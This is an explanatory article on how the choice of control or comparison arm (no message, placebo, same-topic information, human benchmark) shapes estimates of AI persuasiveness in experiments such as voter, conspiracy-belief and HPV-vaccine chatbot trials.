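# Choice of control conditions in studies of AI persuasiveness

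## What the comparison arm does in a persuasion experiment

Research on AI persuasiveness measures how much text written by an AI system changes what people believe, support or do. The system is almost always a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the text is either a fixed message or the model's side of a conversation. Researchers have tested such text on policy questions, vaccination, conspiracy theories, advertising and charitable giving. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work and concludes that LLMs have frequently matched human persuaders and sometimes beaten them. Any such conclusion depends on comparing people who received the AI's text with a comparison arm, a group that received something else or nothing. Studies differ widely in what people in this group read or do.

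### The basic design

Most of the stronger experiments follow one pattern. Participants rate their agreement with a statement on some issue, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to one of several groups, or arms. People in one arm read a message from an AI or talk with one, and people in another do not. Everyone then rates the statement again.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest AI persuasion experiments, with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants filled in a three-item attitude scale, wrote down the reasons for their view, chatted for 2 to 10 turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position, and then repeated the scale. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

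Random assignment makes the arms alike on average at the start, both in their opinions and in traits that nobody measured. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that this is why researchers can interpret a later difference between the groups. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) states formally that under random assignment, and provided that one person's treatment does not affect another's answers, the difference of means is an unbiased estimate of the effect of being assigned to an arm. Because the estimate is of the effect of assignment, someone who gives up on the chatbot after two turns still belongs to the AI arm. People who leave before the final question are a bigger worry, because their absence can make the arms differ again. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants this way, with some signs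 that the arms lost people at different rates. They reran the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the person's starting attitude, and their main results held.

The quantity that comes out of all this is simple:

persuasive effect = mean outcome with AI exposure − mean outcome in the comparison arm

If the AI arm ends at 58 on the 0–100 scale and the comparison arm at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp).

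Subtracting each person's first answer from their last in the AI arm alone would not isolate the AI's effect, because answers also change without any persuader. People reconsider when they see the same question twice, events happen between the two answers, and extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones. Gregorich (2018), in *Controversies and Unresolved Issues in the Design of Randomized Controlled Trials*, lists these among the threats that a randomized comparison protects against, since both arms go through them. Hackenburg and colleagues use the first answers only to make the estimate more precise.

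### Why the second term is a choice of question

In a propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, which Noels and colleagues summarize, the same responses to AI-written articles give a positive or negative effect depending on the comparison group. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read articles by GPT-3, an early LLM, and about 47% of those who read real, human-written propaganda. The GPT-3 articles therefore raised agreement by about 19 points over reading nothing, which is their effect on opinion. Measured against human propaganda, their effect is roughly −4 points, which is the change we would expect if a propagandist replaced human writers with the model.

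The no-article group is a control, meaning a comparison arm in which nobody tries to persuade the participant on the issue measured. The human propaganda is a benchmark, meaning a comparison arm that is itself persuasive or informative. Published work does not use these terms consistently. Noels and colleagues, for example, use "human control condition" for human-written texts that serve as a benchmark. In medicine, an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health found "control" and "comparison" so muddled that it preferred the neutral word "comparator" (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*).

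The panel's more useful contribution is the term *formidability*, which means the amount of change that a comparison arm produces by itself. A well-tested treatment is more formidable than a waiting list. Even arms that look equally empty can differ. In pooled trials on depression and social anxiety, patients on waiting lists improved less than patients who simply received no treatment. So researchers can't assume that a weak-looking comparison arm produces no change. They have to estimate its mean from data, as they do for the AI arm.

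### What an AI conversation bundles together

Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues talked with the model for nine minutes on average. A good deal happens to a person in nine minutes of political argument, and the label "AI persuasion" covers all of it:

- **Time and attention.** She reads, types and concentrates on a task, whatever its topic.
- **Thinking about the topic.** She turns her mind to an issue that she may not have considered for months, and could shift her view with no help from anyone.
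- **Information.** She meets facts, or claims that look like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that one more claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.
- **Argument.** Somebody has selected and arranged the material to favour one side.
- **Interactivity.** The model replies to what she writes, including her objections.
- **The source.** She has views about who or what is talking to her.
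- **Fitting to the person.** The model may have data about her, such as her age, party or starting attitude, and choose its points accordingly.

The source of a message is easy to overlook because the researcher does not write it into the text. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on transcripts of a chatbot arguing with believers in conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive because they thought it accepted anything written down as true. Others may well have believed it knew everything, in which case the same words would carry different weight for different participants. Wardle and colleagues add that no two participants receive the same conversation, since each reply depends on what the person has just typed. A mean for "the AI arm" therefore averages over thousands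 of different treatments.

Random assignment does not show which part of a bundled treatment caused the effect. Dafoe and colleagues studied this problem in survey experiments, where changing one phrase often changes several beliefs. Respondents who are told that a country is "a democracy" also become more likely to place it in Europe. If their support for attacking it then falls, the experiment has correctly measured the effect of the phrase, but it doesn't show whether the belief about democracy or the belief about geography caused the drop. A chatbot is a much larger manipulation than a phrase, so the problem is larger too.

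The comparison arm is the main tool for separating the effects of the different parts of an AI conversation. Subtracting the comparison arm's average outcome from the AI arm's tends to remove the effects of whatever the two arms share, leaving the effects of whatever differs between them.

| Comparison arm | Shared with the AI conversation | Left in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Taking part in the survey and answering its questions | Nearly the whole bundle |
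| Placebo on an unrelated topic | Time and attention; interactivity too, if the placebo is a chat | Thinking about the topic, information, argument, fitting |
| Neutral text on the same topic | Reading, thinking about the topic, some information | Argument, further information, interactivity, source, fitting |
| Human-written message | Reading, thinking about the topic, one-sided argument | The AI's choice of facts and words, interactivity, fitting; source, if participants know it |
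| Live human persuader | Thinking about the topic, argument, interactivity | Speed and amount of information, style; source, if participants know it |
| Static message from the same model | Thinking about the topic, argument, usually the source | Interactivity, with the extra time and text that a conversation brings |
| Generic output from the same model, in the same format | Everything except the use of personal data | Fitting to the person |

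The middle column describes an ideal. A component cancels only if it has the same effect in both arms, which the name of a comparison arm doesn't guarantee. Gregorich writes the outcome in each arm as the sum of a specific effect from the ingredient under study and a nonspecific effect from incidental features of taking part. The treatment arm gives S₁ + N₁ and the comparison arm S₂ + N₂, so the difference is (S₁ − S₂) + (N₁ − N₂). To read this difference as S₁ alone, a researcher must assume that S₂ is zero and that N₁ equals N₂. Researchers cannot check either assumption from a two-arm trial's outcome data alone.

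Procedural details also determine which influences cancel out when the treatment and control groups are compared. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study rated their issue and explained their opinion in writing before any conversation with the model, so even a control group with no persuasive conversation had done some thinking about the topic. A control group that only answered an opinion poll would have less in common with the treatment group, though papers might describe both designs as "no treatment".

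### The total effect as a sum of steps

Suppose that one experiment contained six arms, arranged from the emptiest to the fullest, and let M stand for the mean opinion in an arm at the end. The total effect of an AI dialogue then splits into five steps:

M(AI dialogue) − M(no message)
= [M(placebo) − M(no message)]
\+ [M(neutral same-topic text) − M(placebo)]
\+ [M(human message) − M(neutral same-topic text)]
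\+ [M(AI message) − M(human message)]
\+ [M(AI dialogue) − M(AI message)]

Each middle mean is added once and subtracted once, so these means cancel and the equation holds for any numbers. The means in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Arm | Invented mean | Step from the arm above | AI dialogue minus this arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | – | 8 |
| Placebo on an unrelated topic | 50.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
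| Neutral same-topic text | 52 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Human-written message | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| AI-written message | 54.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| AI dialogue | 58 | 3.5 | – |

The same dialogue, with the same participants ending at 58, can have an estimated effect of 8, 7.5, 6, 4 or 3.5 points, depending on the comparison arm. All five figures are correct, but any of them can mislead readers if the comparison arm isn't named. The problem is worse when a headline divides one effect by another instead of subtracting.

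Smaller differences are also harder to detect, because the number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. If responses vary equally in every arm, detecting the 3.5-point gap between the dialogue and the AI message requires about five times as many participants as detecting the full 8 points, and detecting the half-point gap between the AI and human messages requires 256 times as many. Freedland and colleagues make this point in practical terms about trials that compare a new treatment with an established one. In persuasion research, "no significant difference from human writers" can mean that AI and human writers are equally persuasive or that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

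Steps from the actual literature can't be expected to add up like the invented ones, because they come from different studies, with different issues, populations and models. A placebo-to-neutral step measured on one topic can't be added to a human-to-AI step measured on another as if they came from the same experiment. Freedland and colleagues warn that indirect comparisons, which link separate trials through a shared comparator, are more open to bias than head-to-head trials.

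Even if one team ran all six arms, the effect of adding a feature could depend on which features were already present. Interactivity may add 3.5 points for a persuader who can produce a dozen relevant facts in seconds and much less for one who types slowly. The ladder would then give a different value for interactivity if its steps came in another order. Live human persuaders and personalized output have no natural place in that order, because a human conversation extends the human message and a personalized dialogue extends the generic one.

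### Three questions and the arms that suit them

A persuasion experiment can test whether AI persuades at all, whether it persuades more than some alternative, or which of its features makes it persuasive. Freedland and colleagues classify comparators in behavioural medicine in nearly the same way. They also observe that disagreements about a comparison arm are often really about the purpose of the trial, and that replacing the arm to satisfy a critic can mean the study no longer addresses its original question.

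To find out whether AI persuades at all, researchers need a control group that receives either no message or a placebo. Freedland and colleagues instead class placebos among the tools for learning how a treatment works, because a sham therapy keeps the setting and removes the active ingredient. The role of the placebo is less settled in survey experiments, where Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use placebos inconsistently.

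To test whether AI persuades more than an alternative, a study needs a benchmark arm, which should be whatever would otherwise be used. Gregorich argues that trials meant to guide policy should compare a new programme with current practice, since the decision is between those two. For a campaign that already sends leaflets, the benchmark should be the leaflet. If an AI message and a human message perform equally well, both may have moved opinion by several points or neither may have moved it at all, and only a control arm can show which. Goldstein and colleagues included both kinds of arm and found that GPT-3 articles raised agreement by about 19 points, about 4 points less than the human propaganda did.

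To identify which feature of an AI makes it more persuasive, an experiment needs an arm that matches the AI arm in everything except that feature. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) starts with a benchmark comparison and then adds such an arm. Across its four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, AI beat skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI differed from the humans in many ways, so this result did not show why it won. The researchers then restricted the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, and expert humans could tie with it after coaching. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from supplying information rapidly, which further contests against the unrestricted AI could not have shown.

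Comparisons of features often omit the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues left theirs out when they compared instructions to the model. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than simply instructing it to be as persuasive as possible. Compared with the control group, the two instructions produced effects of 10.60 and 8.34 points, respectively. The difference between the instructions is a better measure of what the facts-and-evidence instruction adds, while the differences from the control group are better measures of the whole conversation's effect.

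Even this comparison changed more than one thing. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Either the extra facts or the extra falsehoods could have persuaded people. In a further arm, the team explicitly told a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up. Its claims were about 2.5 points less accurate than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, and it was not significantly more persuasive. This suggests that the falsehoods were not the cause, but the evidence is weak because accuracy changed so little.

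## No message, or a placebo on an unrelated topic

The simplest control group reads nothing and talks to nobody. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* used such a group to study AI-written messages on ten political issues. Three quarters of the participants read a message by one of 24 models, 5% read a message by a human, and 20% saw no message. The average opinion in this last group is an estimate of what the readers would have thought without a message.

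### What a no-message control removes

A no-message control accounts for the drift in answers that occurs without any persuader, as long as both groups answer the same questions at the same times.

Outside events are the most obvious cause of opinion change besides the message. They hardly matter within a single short survey but matter a good deal in follow-ups. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change votes in US, Canadian and Polish elections, and contacted US participants again more than a month later. A month of election news could easily move opinion further than the chatbot did.

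Answering the same question twice can also change the answer, because people reconsider or try to look consistent. A no-message group answers twice too, so this effect cancels out when the groups are compared. It would not cancel out if the first answer changed how people respond to the message, for example by committing them to a view and making them harder to persuade. The evidence on this is fairly reassuring. An influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, as described in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), found that asking the outcome question before the treatment does not bias the estimated effect and makes it much more precise. Researchers on AI persuasion have adopted this design. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, for instance, respondents answered the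 same three policy questions before and after the treatment.

The third cause, regression to the mean, is harder to see. Any answer on a 0–100 scale contains some noise, and people with very high first answers are disproportionately people whose noise happened to point upwards. Their second answers will tend to be lower. If answers are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected second answer is

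average + r × (first answer − average)

where r is the correlation between first and second answers. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, found a correlation of about 0.5 for single questions and 0.9 for an index of several questions in a study of attitudes to abortion. Take someone who answers 90 when the average is 50. With r at 0.9 we would expect 86 the second time, and with r at 0.5 only 70, although nobody has tried to persuade her. Two answers a few minutes apart should correlate more strongly than answers from separate surveys, so the drift in a chatbot study is probably smaller than this.

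Over a whole sample the drift cancels out, because answers below the average rise as those above it fall. It becomes a problem when researchers analyze people chosen for their starting position, such as believers in a conspiracy theory or firm opponents of a policy. The AI then usually pushes their answers in the direction they would have drifted anyway.

### Before and after, without a second group

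The Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues illustrates the trouble this can cause. Participants talked with an AI that argued for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, the leaders of the two main parties. The AI also tried to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote, and participants rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100.

Carney supporters who began below 100 rose by 5.44 points after talking with the pro-Carney AI, while those who began at exactly 100 fell by 1.23 points. We would expect some of this pattern from regression to the mean alone, because people who answered 100 can only stay there or fall, while people below 100 have room to rise. The rise may therefore overstate the AI's success, and the fall may not be a backfire.

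However, Carney supporters who talked with the pro-Carney AI ended up only 0.45 points more likely to vote than those who talked with its rival, a difference that could easily be chance. The rival AI is a reasonable control here because it was instructed to leave these people's chances of voting unchanged. Part of the 5.44 points may still be a real effect, since there was weak evidence that the AI had a larger effect on people who were less certain to vote, but the before-and-after figures don't show how much.

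The election experiments had no neutral group for their main question, whom people would vote for. The chatbot argued for one candidate in one arm and for the opponent in the other. This design is stricter than a no-message control in one respect, because the effects of spending time with a chatbot, thinking about the election and arguing with a machine occur in both arms and cancel out. But the difference between the arms combines two persuasive effects. If the pro-Carney AI adds *a* points to Carney's support and the pro-Poilievre AI takes away *b*, the difference is *a* + *b*.

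In Canada, participants in the pro-Carney arm were 8.43 percentage points more likely to choose Carney than those in the other arm. Within the pro-Carney arm, support for him rose by 4.99 points. The corresponding figures for Kamala Harris in the US experiment were 3.06 and 2.13 points. A campaign using a chatbot with no opposing chatbot should expect an effect closer to the smaller figures, though these include any change that would have happened without a conversation.

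### Nonspecific effects and what a placebo subtracts

A no-message control accounts for drift, but the estimate still includes almost all the effects of the AI conversation, some of which have little to do with persuasion. Reading or typing for several minutes can tire people, cheer them up, annoy them or make them concentrate harder, and any of these could change how they use a rating scale. These are the nonspecific effects in Gregorich's formula.

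A placebo gives the comparison group a similar task on an unrelated topic, so that the task's nonspecific effects, such as changes in fatigue or mood, cancel out. This works only if the placebo's topic doesn't affect the opinion being studied and the two tasks have equal nonspecific effects. If the experiment also has a no-message group, the difference between that group and the placebo group shows how large these effects are. They can be positive or negative, so switching from a no-message control to a placebo may shrink or enlarge the estimate.

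Porter and Velez found that survey researchers use placebos inconsistently. The underlying problem, they argue, is that researchers seldom know which nonspecific effects they need to subtract, so they have no principled way to choose a placebo text. The estimated effect then depends on whichever text they choose, such as a paragraph about gardening or the weather.

Suppose the true effect of a message is τ and placebo text j shifts the outcome by δⱼ. The experiment will estimate τ − δⱼ. With a single placebo, adding participants does not remove δⱼ, because everyone in the placebo group reads the same text. If each participant in that group reads a different text, the estimate becomes τ minus the average of many δⱼ, and the peculiarities of individual texts tend to cancel. Porter and Velez call this an "agnostic" approach, because researchers average over many placebos when they cannot justify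 any one of them.

Averaging over many placebo texts doesn't remove an effect that all of them share. If reading any news story slightly worsens people's mood, using five thousand stories instead of one won't change that. When the treatment is also a news story, the researcher wants the placebo to have this effect, because it then occurs in both arms.

### Five thousand placebos

Porter and Velez used GPT-2, an early language model trained on more than a million news pages, to generate 5,000 short news-like passages. They tested the passages in two experiments with 2,975 participants. Their appendix describes a public database of 4,696 passages, from which survey software can fetch one at random for each respondent.

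The first experiment was about a proposal to forgive student loans in the United States. One group read a paragraph warning that it would damage the economy and burden taxpayers. A second group read a random GPT-2 passage. The third group, which Porter and Velez call the pure control, saw only the words "Please continue." Everyone then rated the proposal on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

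The second experiment adapted a well-known study of how news stories frame an issue. Participants gave their views on whether Ohio State University should allow the Ku Klux Klan to demonstrate on its campus. One group first read an article that emphasized free speech, a second read an article that emphasized public safety, a third read a GPT-2 passage, and a fourth saw "Please continue." The effects below are in standard deviations of the outcome.

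| Message | Effect against "Please continue" | Effect against GPT-2 placebos |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech article | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Public safety article | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Student loans paragraph | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Porter and Velez observe that the placebo gave a smaller estimate of the effect than the pure control in two cases out of three, but those two cases are not independent. Both are articles about the Klan that were compared with the same placebo and pure control groups, so both reductions of 0.03 come from a single difference between those groups. That difference was not statistically significant, and the student loans experiment showed no difference. These results suggest that the nonspecific effects of short texts are small or absent.

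A small shift can still change a paper's conclusion. The public safety article had a statistically significant effect compared with "Please continue" but not compared with the placebos. A researcher who used only one of these controls would have reported either that the article works or that there is no good evidence that it does, depending on the control.

The GPT-2 passages also had to be believable as news. After giving their opinions, participants rated whether the text they had read described real events and whether a human or a computer had written it. They judged the placebos significantly less likely than the real articles to be true or written by a human, although most still had moderate confidence in them. A reader who notices that a story makes no sense may become suspicious or amused, giving the placebo a nonspecific effect that the treatment lacks. Porter and Velez expected better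 models to reduce the problem.

Based on their own empirical work in *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Crabtree and Marx advise researchers to be cautious about using GPT-2 to write placebo texts. A current model would write far more convincing ones, but their topics might still not be neutral. A model that imitates the news will sometimes produce stories about politics or the economy, and someone who has just read about a government deficit is not an ideal control for a message about student loans.

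### A conversation as the placebo

A paragraph of unrelated text is a poor match for several minutes of argument with a chatbot, so experiments with dialogues can instead give the control group a dialogue on an unrelated topic. This is an active control because the control group does a task similar to the treatment group's. Lin and colleagues used one in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalized and regulated psychedelic substances.

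All participants first read an explanation of the measure, rated their position from 0 ("Strongly No") to 100 ("Strongly Yes"), and wrote down their reasons. Then they talked with an AI. In the treatment groups, it argued for a yes vote or for a no vote and used their written reasons to choose its arguments. In the control group, it tried to persuade them that cats are better than dogs. In every group, the AI had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, use everyday language, and keep replies short, ideally under 200 words. Afterwards, the researchers compared the groups' support for the measure.

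An AI that argues for cats is a better placebo than a neutral chat about pets. Both would match the time, the typing and the novelty of talking with a machine, but the arguing AI also reproduces the experience of having a machine try to change one's mind. If that experience makes people generally more agreeable, or more stubborn, it should do so in both the treatment and control groups.

Lin and colleagues varied the comparison arm by type of participant. The table shows the number of people in each combination of arm and initial support for the measure.

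| Support at the start | AI for yes | AI for no | Cats against dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 50 | – | 49 |
| 20 to 80 | 95 | 98 | – |
| Above 80 | – | 107 | 102 |

Only people with extreme views had the control conversation about cats, and theirs are the results that regression to the mean would bias most. Someone who starts at 5 will probably answer a little higher the second time, even without persuasion, and the AI arguing for a yes vote is also trying to raise her answer. Without the control, both increases would be attributed to the AI. For people in the middle, whose answers don't drift strongly in either direction, the researchers compared the two opposing AIs with each other. The estimate for this group therefore adds two persuasive effects together, while the estimate for each extreme group contains only one. A reader who compares the three estimates to find the most persuadable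 group will be misled unless she allows for this difference.

The two conversations were closely but not completely matched. Unlike the ballot AIs, the cat AI did not receive the participant's written reasons and was instructed to avoid false statements. The difference between the arms therefore includes the effects of tailoring arguments to the participant and of any falsehoods that this instruction would have prevented. The comparison can still test whether this AI, used in this way, can change votes, but it can't attribute the effect to the arguments alone.

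In the best-known study with a placebo conversation, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it. GPT-4 Turbo then used evidence to argue against that theory over three rounds of conversation. The control group talked with the model about an unrelated subject, such as the American medical system or the merits of cats and dogs. The treatment reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, while belief in the control group hardly changed. The reduction was still there two months later.

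The control group's result matters as much as the headline figure. All the participants started out as believers, so some decline from regression to the mean was to be expected, and describing the theory in writing might have exposed its weak points to them. The control group shows that these influences, along with the experience of chatting with a fluent AI, account for very little of the change.

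Even with a careful placebo, someone who has just heard several paragraphs in favour of a ballot measure can guess which answer the researchers hope to see and may give it out of politeness, while someone who has heard about cats has no such clue. Participants' expectations therefore matter, but accounts of them differ. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the paper by Lin and colleagues, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the paper's supplement, however, the researchers in the US election experiment introduced the AI as neutral and explained its persuasive instructions in the debriefing. Concealing the AI's purpose makes it harder to guess, but participants can easily infer it if the AI keeps praising one candidate.

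### Arguments against indisputable facts

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a control condition in which participants read arguments by Claude 2 that tried to refute indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. This control fits neither category. In the other conditions, participants rated their support for a claim about a policy issue on a seven-point scale, read an argument for the claim by a human or a model, and rated their support again. Anthropic measured persuasiveness as the change between the two ratings.

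Opinions about these facts barely changed, as the researchers had expected. This is evidence that participants were paying attention, because their ratings of the facts would also have moved if they had been clicking at random or agreeing with whatever they had just read.

A control group that rates the freezing point of water provides weaker evidence about how the policy ratings would have changed without an argument. Nearly everyone is certain that water freezes at 0°C, so people's first and second ratings are both near the end of the scale and vary little. Opinions on an unfamiliar policy question are much less settled and may drift by half a point when people see the question again. To measure that drift, some participants would have to rate the same policy claims twice and read nothing about them in between.

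The Anthropic control also differs from a placebo in content. Its participants read a direct attack on the statement they were rating, whereas a placebo contains nothing relevant to the question participants answer. The near-zero result shows that people resist bad arguments against things they know, and it would probably have been the same regardless of any nonspecific effects of reading.

### Comparing completers with completers

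A placebo conversation also shows who in the comparison group would have taken part in the persuasive conversation if offered it, since not everyone who is offered a conversation will have it.

Broockman and colleagues explain how using an untouched control group dilutes the measured effect of door-to-door canvassing. Suppose canvassers speak to 20% of the people on their list, and a conversation changes support for a policy by 5 percentage points. The researchers don't know who in the control group would have opened the door, so they have to compare everyone assigned to canvassing with everyone who wasn't. Four fifths of the canvassing group never spoke to a canvasser, so the measured difference shrinks to 5 × 0.20 = 1 point.

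To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, the researchers need about 80,000 survey responses. If every door had opened, the effect would have been five times larger, and 3,200 responses would have been enough, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

With a placebo, canvassers also visit the control group but talk about something unrelated, such as recycling. The researchers then compare the people who opened the door in each group, and the difference is back to 5 points. They need 3,200 people to open the door, which at a contact rate of 20% means knocking on 16,000 doors, and they survey only those 3,200. At the example's prices of $3 per attempted visit and $5 per survey, the cost falls from $520,000 to $64,000.

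The general formulas are short. If N is the number of people assigned, A the share who can be reached and σ² the variance of the outcome, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

4σ² / (N × A²) without a placebo
4σ² / (N × A) with a placebo

so the placebo saves one factor of A. When A is 0.2 the saving is enormous. Online experiments with chatbots are a different case, because people who have agreed to take a survey mostly finish it. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, 2,306 of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions completed the study, or 94%. With A at 0.94, incomplete participation raises the required sample by about 13% without a placebo and 6% with one. Nobody would invent a placebo conversation for the sake of that.

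In online studies, the better reason to use a placebo is to reduce bias from dropout. A participant who closes the browser halfway through a conversation usually leaves no final answer, so researchers cannot simply count her in the AI group as they would count someone who never opened the door to a canvasser. Suppose 10% of people dislike chatbots enough to leave, and they average 40 on an opinion scale while everyone else averages 50. A no-message group keeps all of them and averages 49. The AI group loses the 10% and averages 50 even if the AI persuades nobody. The estimated effect is then 1 point, all of it due to dropout. If the comparison group also has to talk to a chatbot, most of the same people will leave that group too.

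In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee pointed out that people willing to continue the conversations in the US experiment may also be more open to language models. Lin and colleagues tested for different dropout rates in the pro-Harris and pro-Trump arms and found no sign of them. This supports the comparison between the two arms but does not resolve the referee's concern. If both arms lost people who distrust chatbots, the estimate is sound for those who stayed but may be too high for the electorate.

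Broockman and colleagues list three assumptions that make it fair to compare only the people who completed the treatment or the placebo. The treatment and the placebo must reach the same kinds of people, the placebo must not affect the outcome, and the same kinds of people must drop out of both groups afterwards. A study that uses a chatbot conversation about politics as the treatment and one about cats as the placebo could violate the first assumption, because people who hate political arguments may quit the political conversation but finish the one about cats.

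Canvassing studies reduce this risk by counting people as reached once they have opened the door and identified themselves, before either script begins. An online experiment can likewise include people in the analysis once they enter the chat, before the AI reveals its topic, and try to get final answers from those who leave later. Researchers can also survey people before the conversation to check whether those who remain in each group started with similar opinions.

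### What an unrelated topic leaves in the estimate

Even a perfect placebo conversation gives participants no information about psychedelics. When Lin and colleagues subtract the result for the placebo group, which talked about cats, from the result for the group that heard the case for legalization, the difference includes the effect of every relevant fact the AI supplied, including facts that another source could have supplied. A voter who knew little about the measure might have changed their view just as much after ten minutes with an official voter guide.

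The experiment removes a little of this, because the people who talked about cats had also read the explanation of the measure and written down their reasons beforehand. But anything people learned from the conversation itself is still counted as part of the AI's effect.

The Klan experiment by Porter and Velez suggests how misleading this can be. Average opinion in the placebo group was closer to that of both article groups than average opinion in the pure control group was, which is possible only if both articles had pushed opinion in the same direction. Yet one article defended the Klan's right to rally on campus and the other argued that safety should come first. Porter and Velez do not discuss this pattern, which is inferred from their published averages, but the texts offer a plausible explanation. Both articles contained the same paragraph reporting that numerous courts had upheld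 the Klan's right to speak and hold rallies on public grounds. If that information raised support for allowing the rally, it may have outweighed the safety argument that followed it.

If the placebo is about an unrelated topic, all of such a change counts as the message's effect, and a reader would naturally assume that the message's argument caused it. Measuring the argument's contribution would have required another group that read only the paragraph about the courts.

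## Comparison with information people could get anyway

The Klan experiment lacked a group that read only the paragraph about the courts, which would have been a same-topic comparison. People in a same-topic arm receive information on the issue that the researchers measure, but not from an AI instructed to persuade them. They may read a leaflet, use a search engine or question a chatbot that hasn't been told to argue for a side. Subtracting their average outcome from that of the persuasive AI arm removes the effects of thinking about the topic and of learning facts that both arms provide.

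This comparison estimates how much the persuasive AI adds to a source that people already have. Even if the estimate is zero, the AI may have persuaded people, but no more than that source would have.

### The HPV vaccine trial

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with official leaflets on human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. The trial randomized 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had a child eligible for the HPV vaccine who, as far as they knew, had not yet received it. An earlier preprint of the same trial, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), reported somewhat different results.

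Parents first rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 27. At least a week later, they entered one of four groups. The first saw no message. The second spent at least three minutes reading public health materials of 589 to 680 words from their own government. The other two spent at least three minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination. One of these groups used a default chatbot that wrote in the model's usual style, with long replies and bullet points, and the other used a conversational chatbot that kept its replies short and informal. The chatbots wrote about 620 words per conversation on average, so parents in the last three groups had roughly the same amount to read.

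Compared with no message, the materials raised intentions by a Cohen's d of 0.53, the default chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational chatbot by 0.33. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which here was about 25 points. The table gives these results in points on the 0–100 scale and also compares the chatbots directly with the materials. An asterisk marks a difference whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

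| Comparison | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials minus no message | 13.48* | 6.10* | 5.88* |
| Default chatbot minus no message | 12.13* | 3.28 | 3.71 |
| Conversational chatbot minus no message | 8.42* | 3.82* | 2.96 |
| Default chatbot minus materials | −1.35 | −2.81 | −2.17 |
| Conversational chatbot minus materials | −5.05* | −2.28 | −2.92 |

A three-minute chat with the default chatbot raised vaccination intentions by 12 points compared with no message, but showed no added benefit over the leaflet. With only one of these control groups, the researchers would have reported only one of these results. The difference between the chatbot and the leaflet was −1.35, with a confidence interval from about −5.9 to 3.2, so the chatbot could be noticeably worse than the leaflet or slightly better.

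After 45 days, only the materials still had a statistically significant effect compared with no message. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), a news article from the university that led the trial, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the effect of reading the web page lasted longer than that of the chatbot. The trial provides good evidence that the materials had a lasting effect, but little evidence that it lasted longer than the chatbots' effects. The materials' effect was larger, at 5.88 points with an interval starting at 2.09, while the default chatbot's was 3.71 points with an interval starting at −0.05, just short of significance. But the 2.17-point difference between them could easily be chance, as could the 2.92-point difference between the materials and the conversational chatbot.

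The effects also seem to fade faster in standard deviations than in points. The materials' d fell by about two thirds, from 0.53 to 0.17, while their effect in points fell by a little over half. The published figures imply that the standard deviation was about 25 points immediately after the treatment and 35 at follow-up, so the same effect in points gives a smaller d at follow-up.

In the preprint, the materials outperformed the conversational chatbot by 5.6 points at 45 days, a statistically significant difference, but that analysis covered only the 930 parents who completed the study and passed the researchers' checks. The published analysis includes all 1,297 randomized parents, which requires an assumption about the missing answers, and the difference falls to 2.9 points and is no longer significant. The preprint's sample contained 271 of the 325 parents assigned to the materials (83%)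 but only 449 of the 648 assigned to a chatbot (69%), and the parents missing from it had started out slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general.

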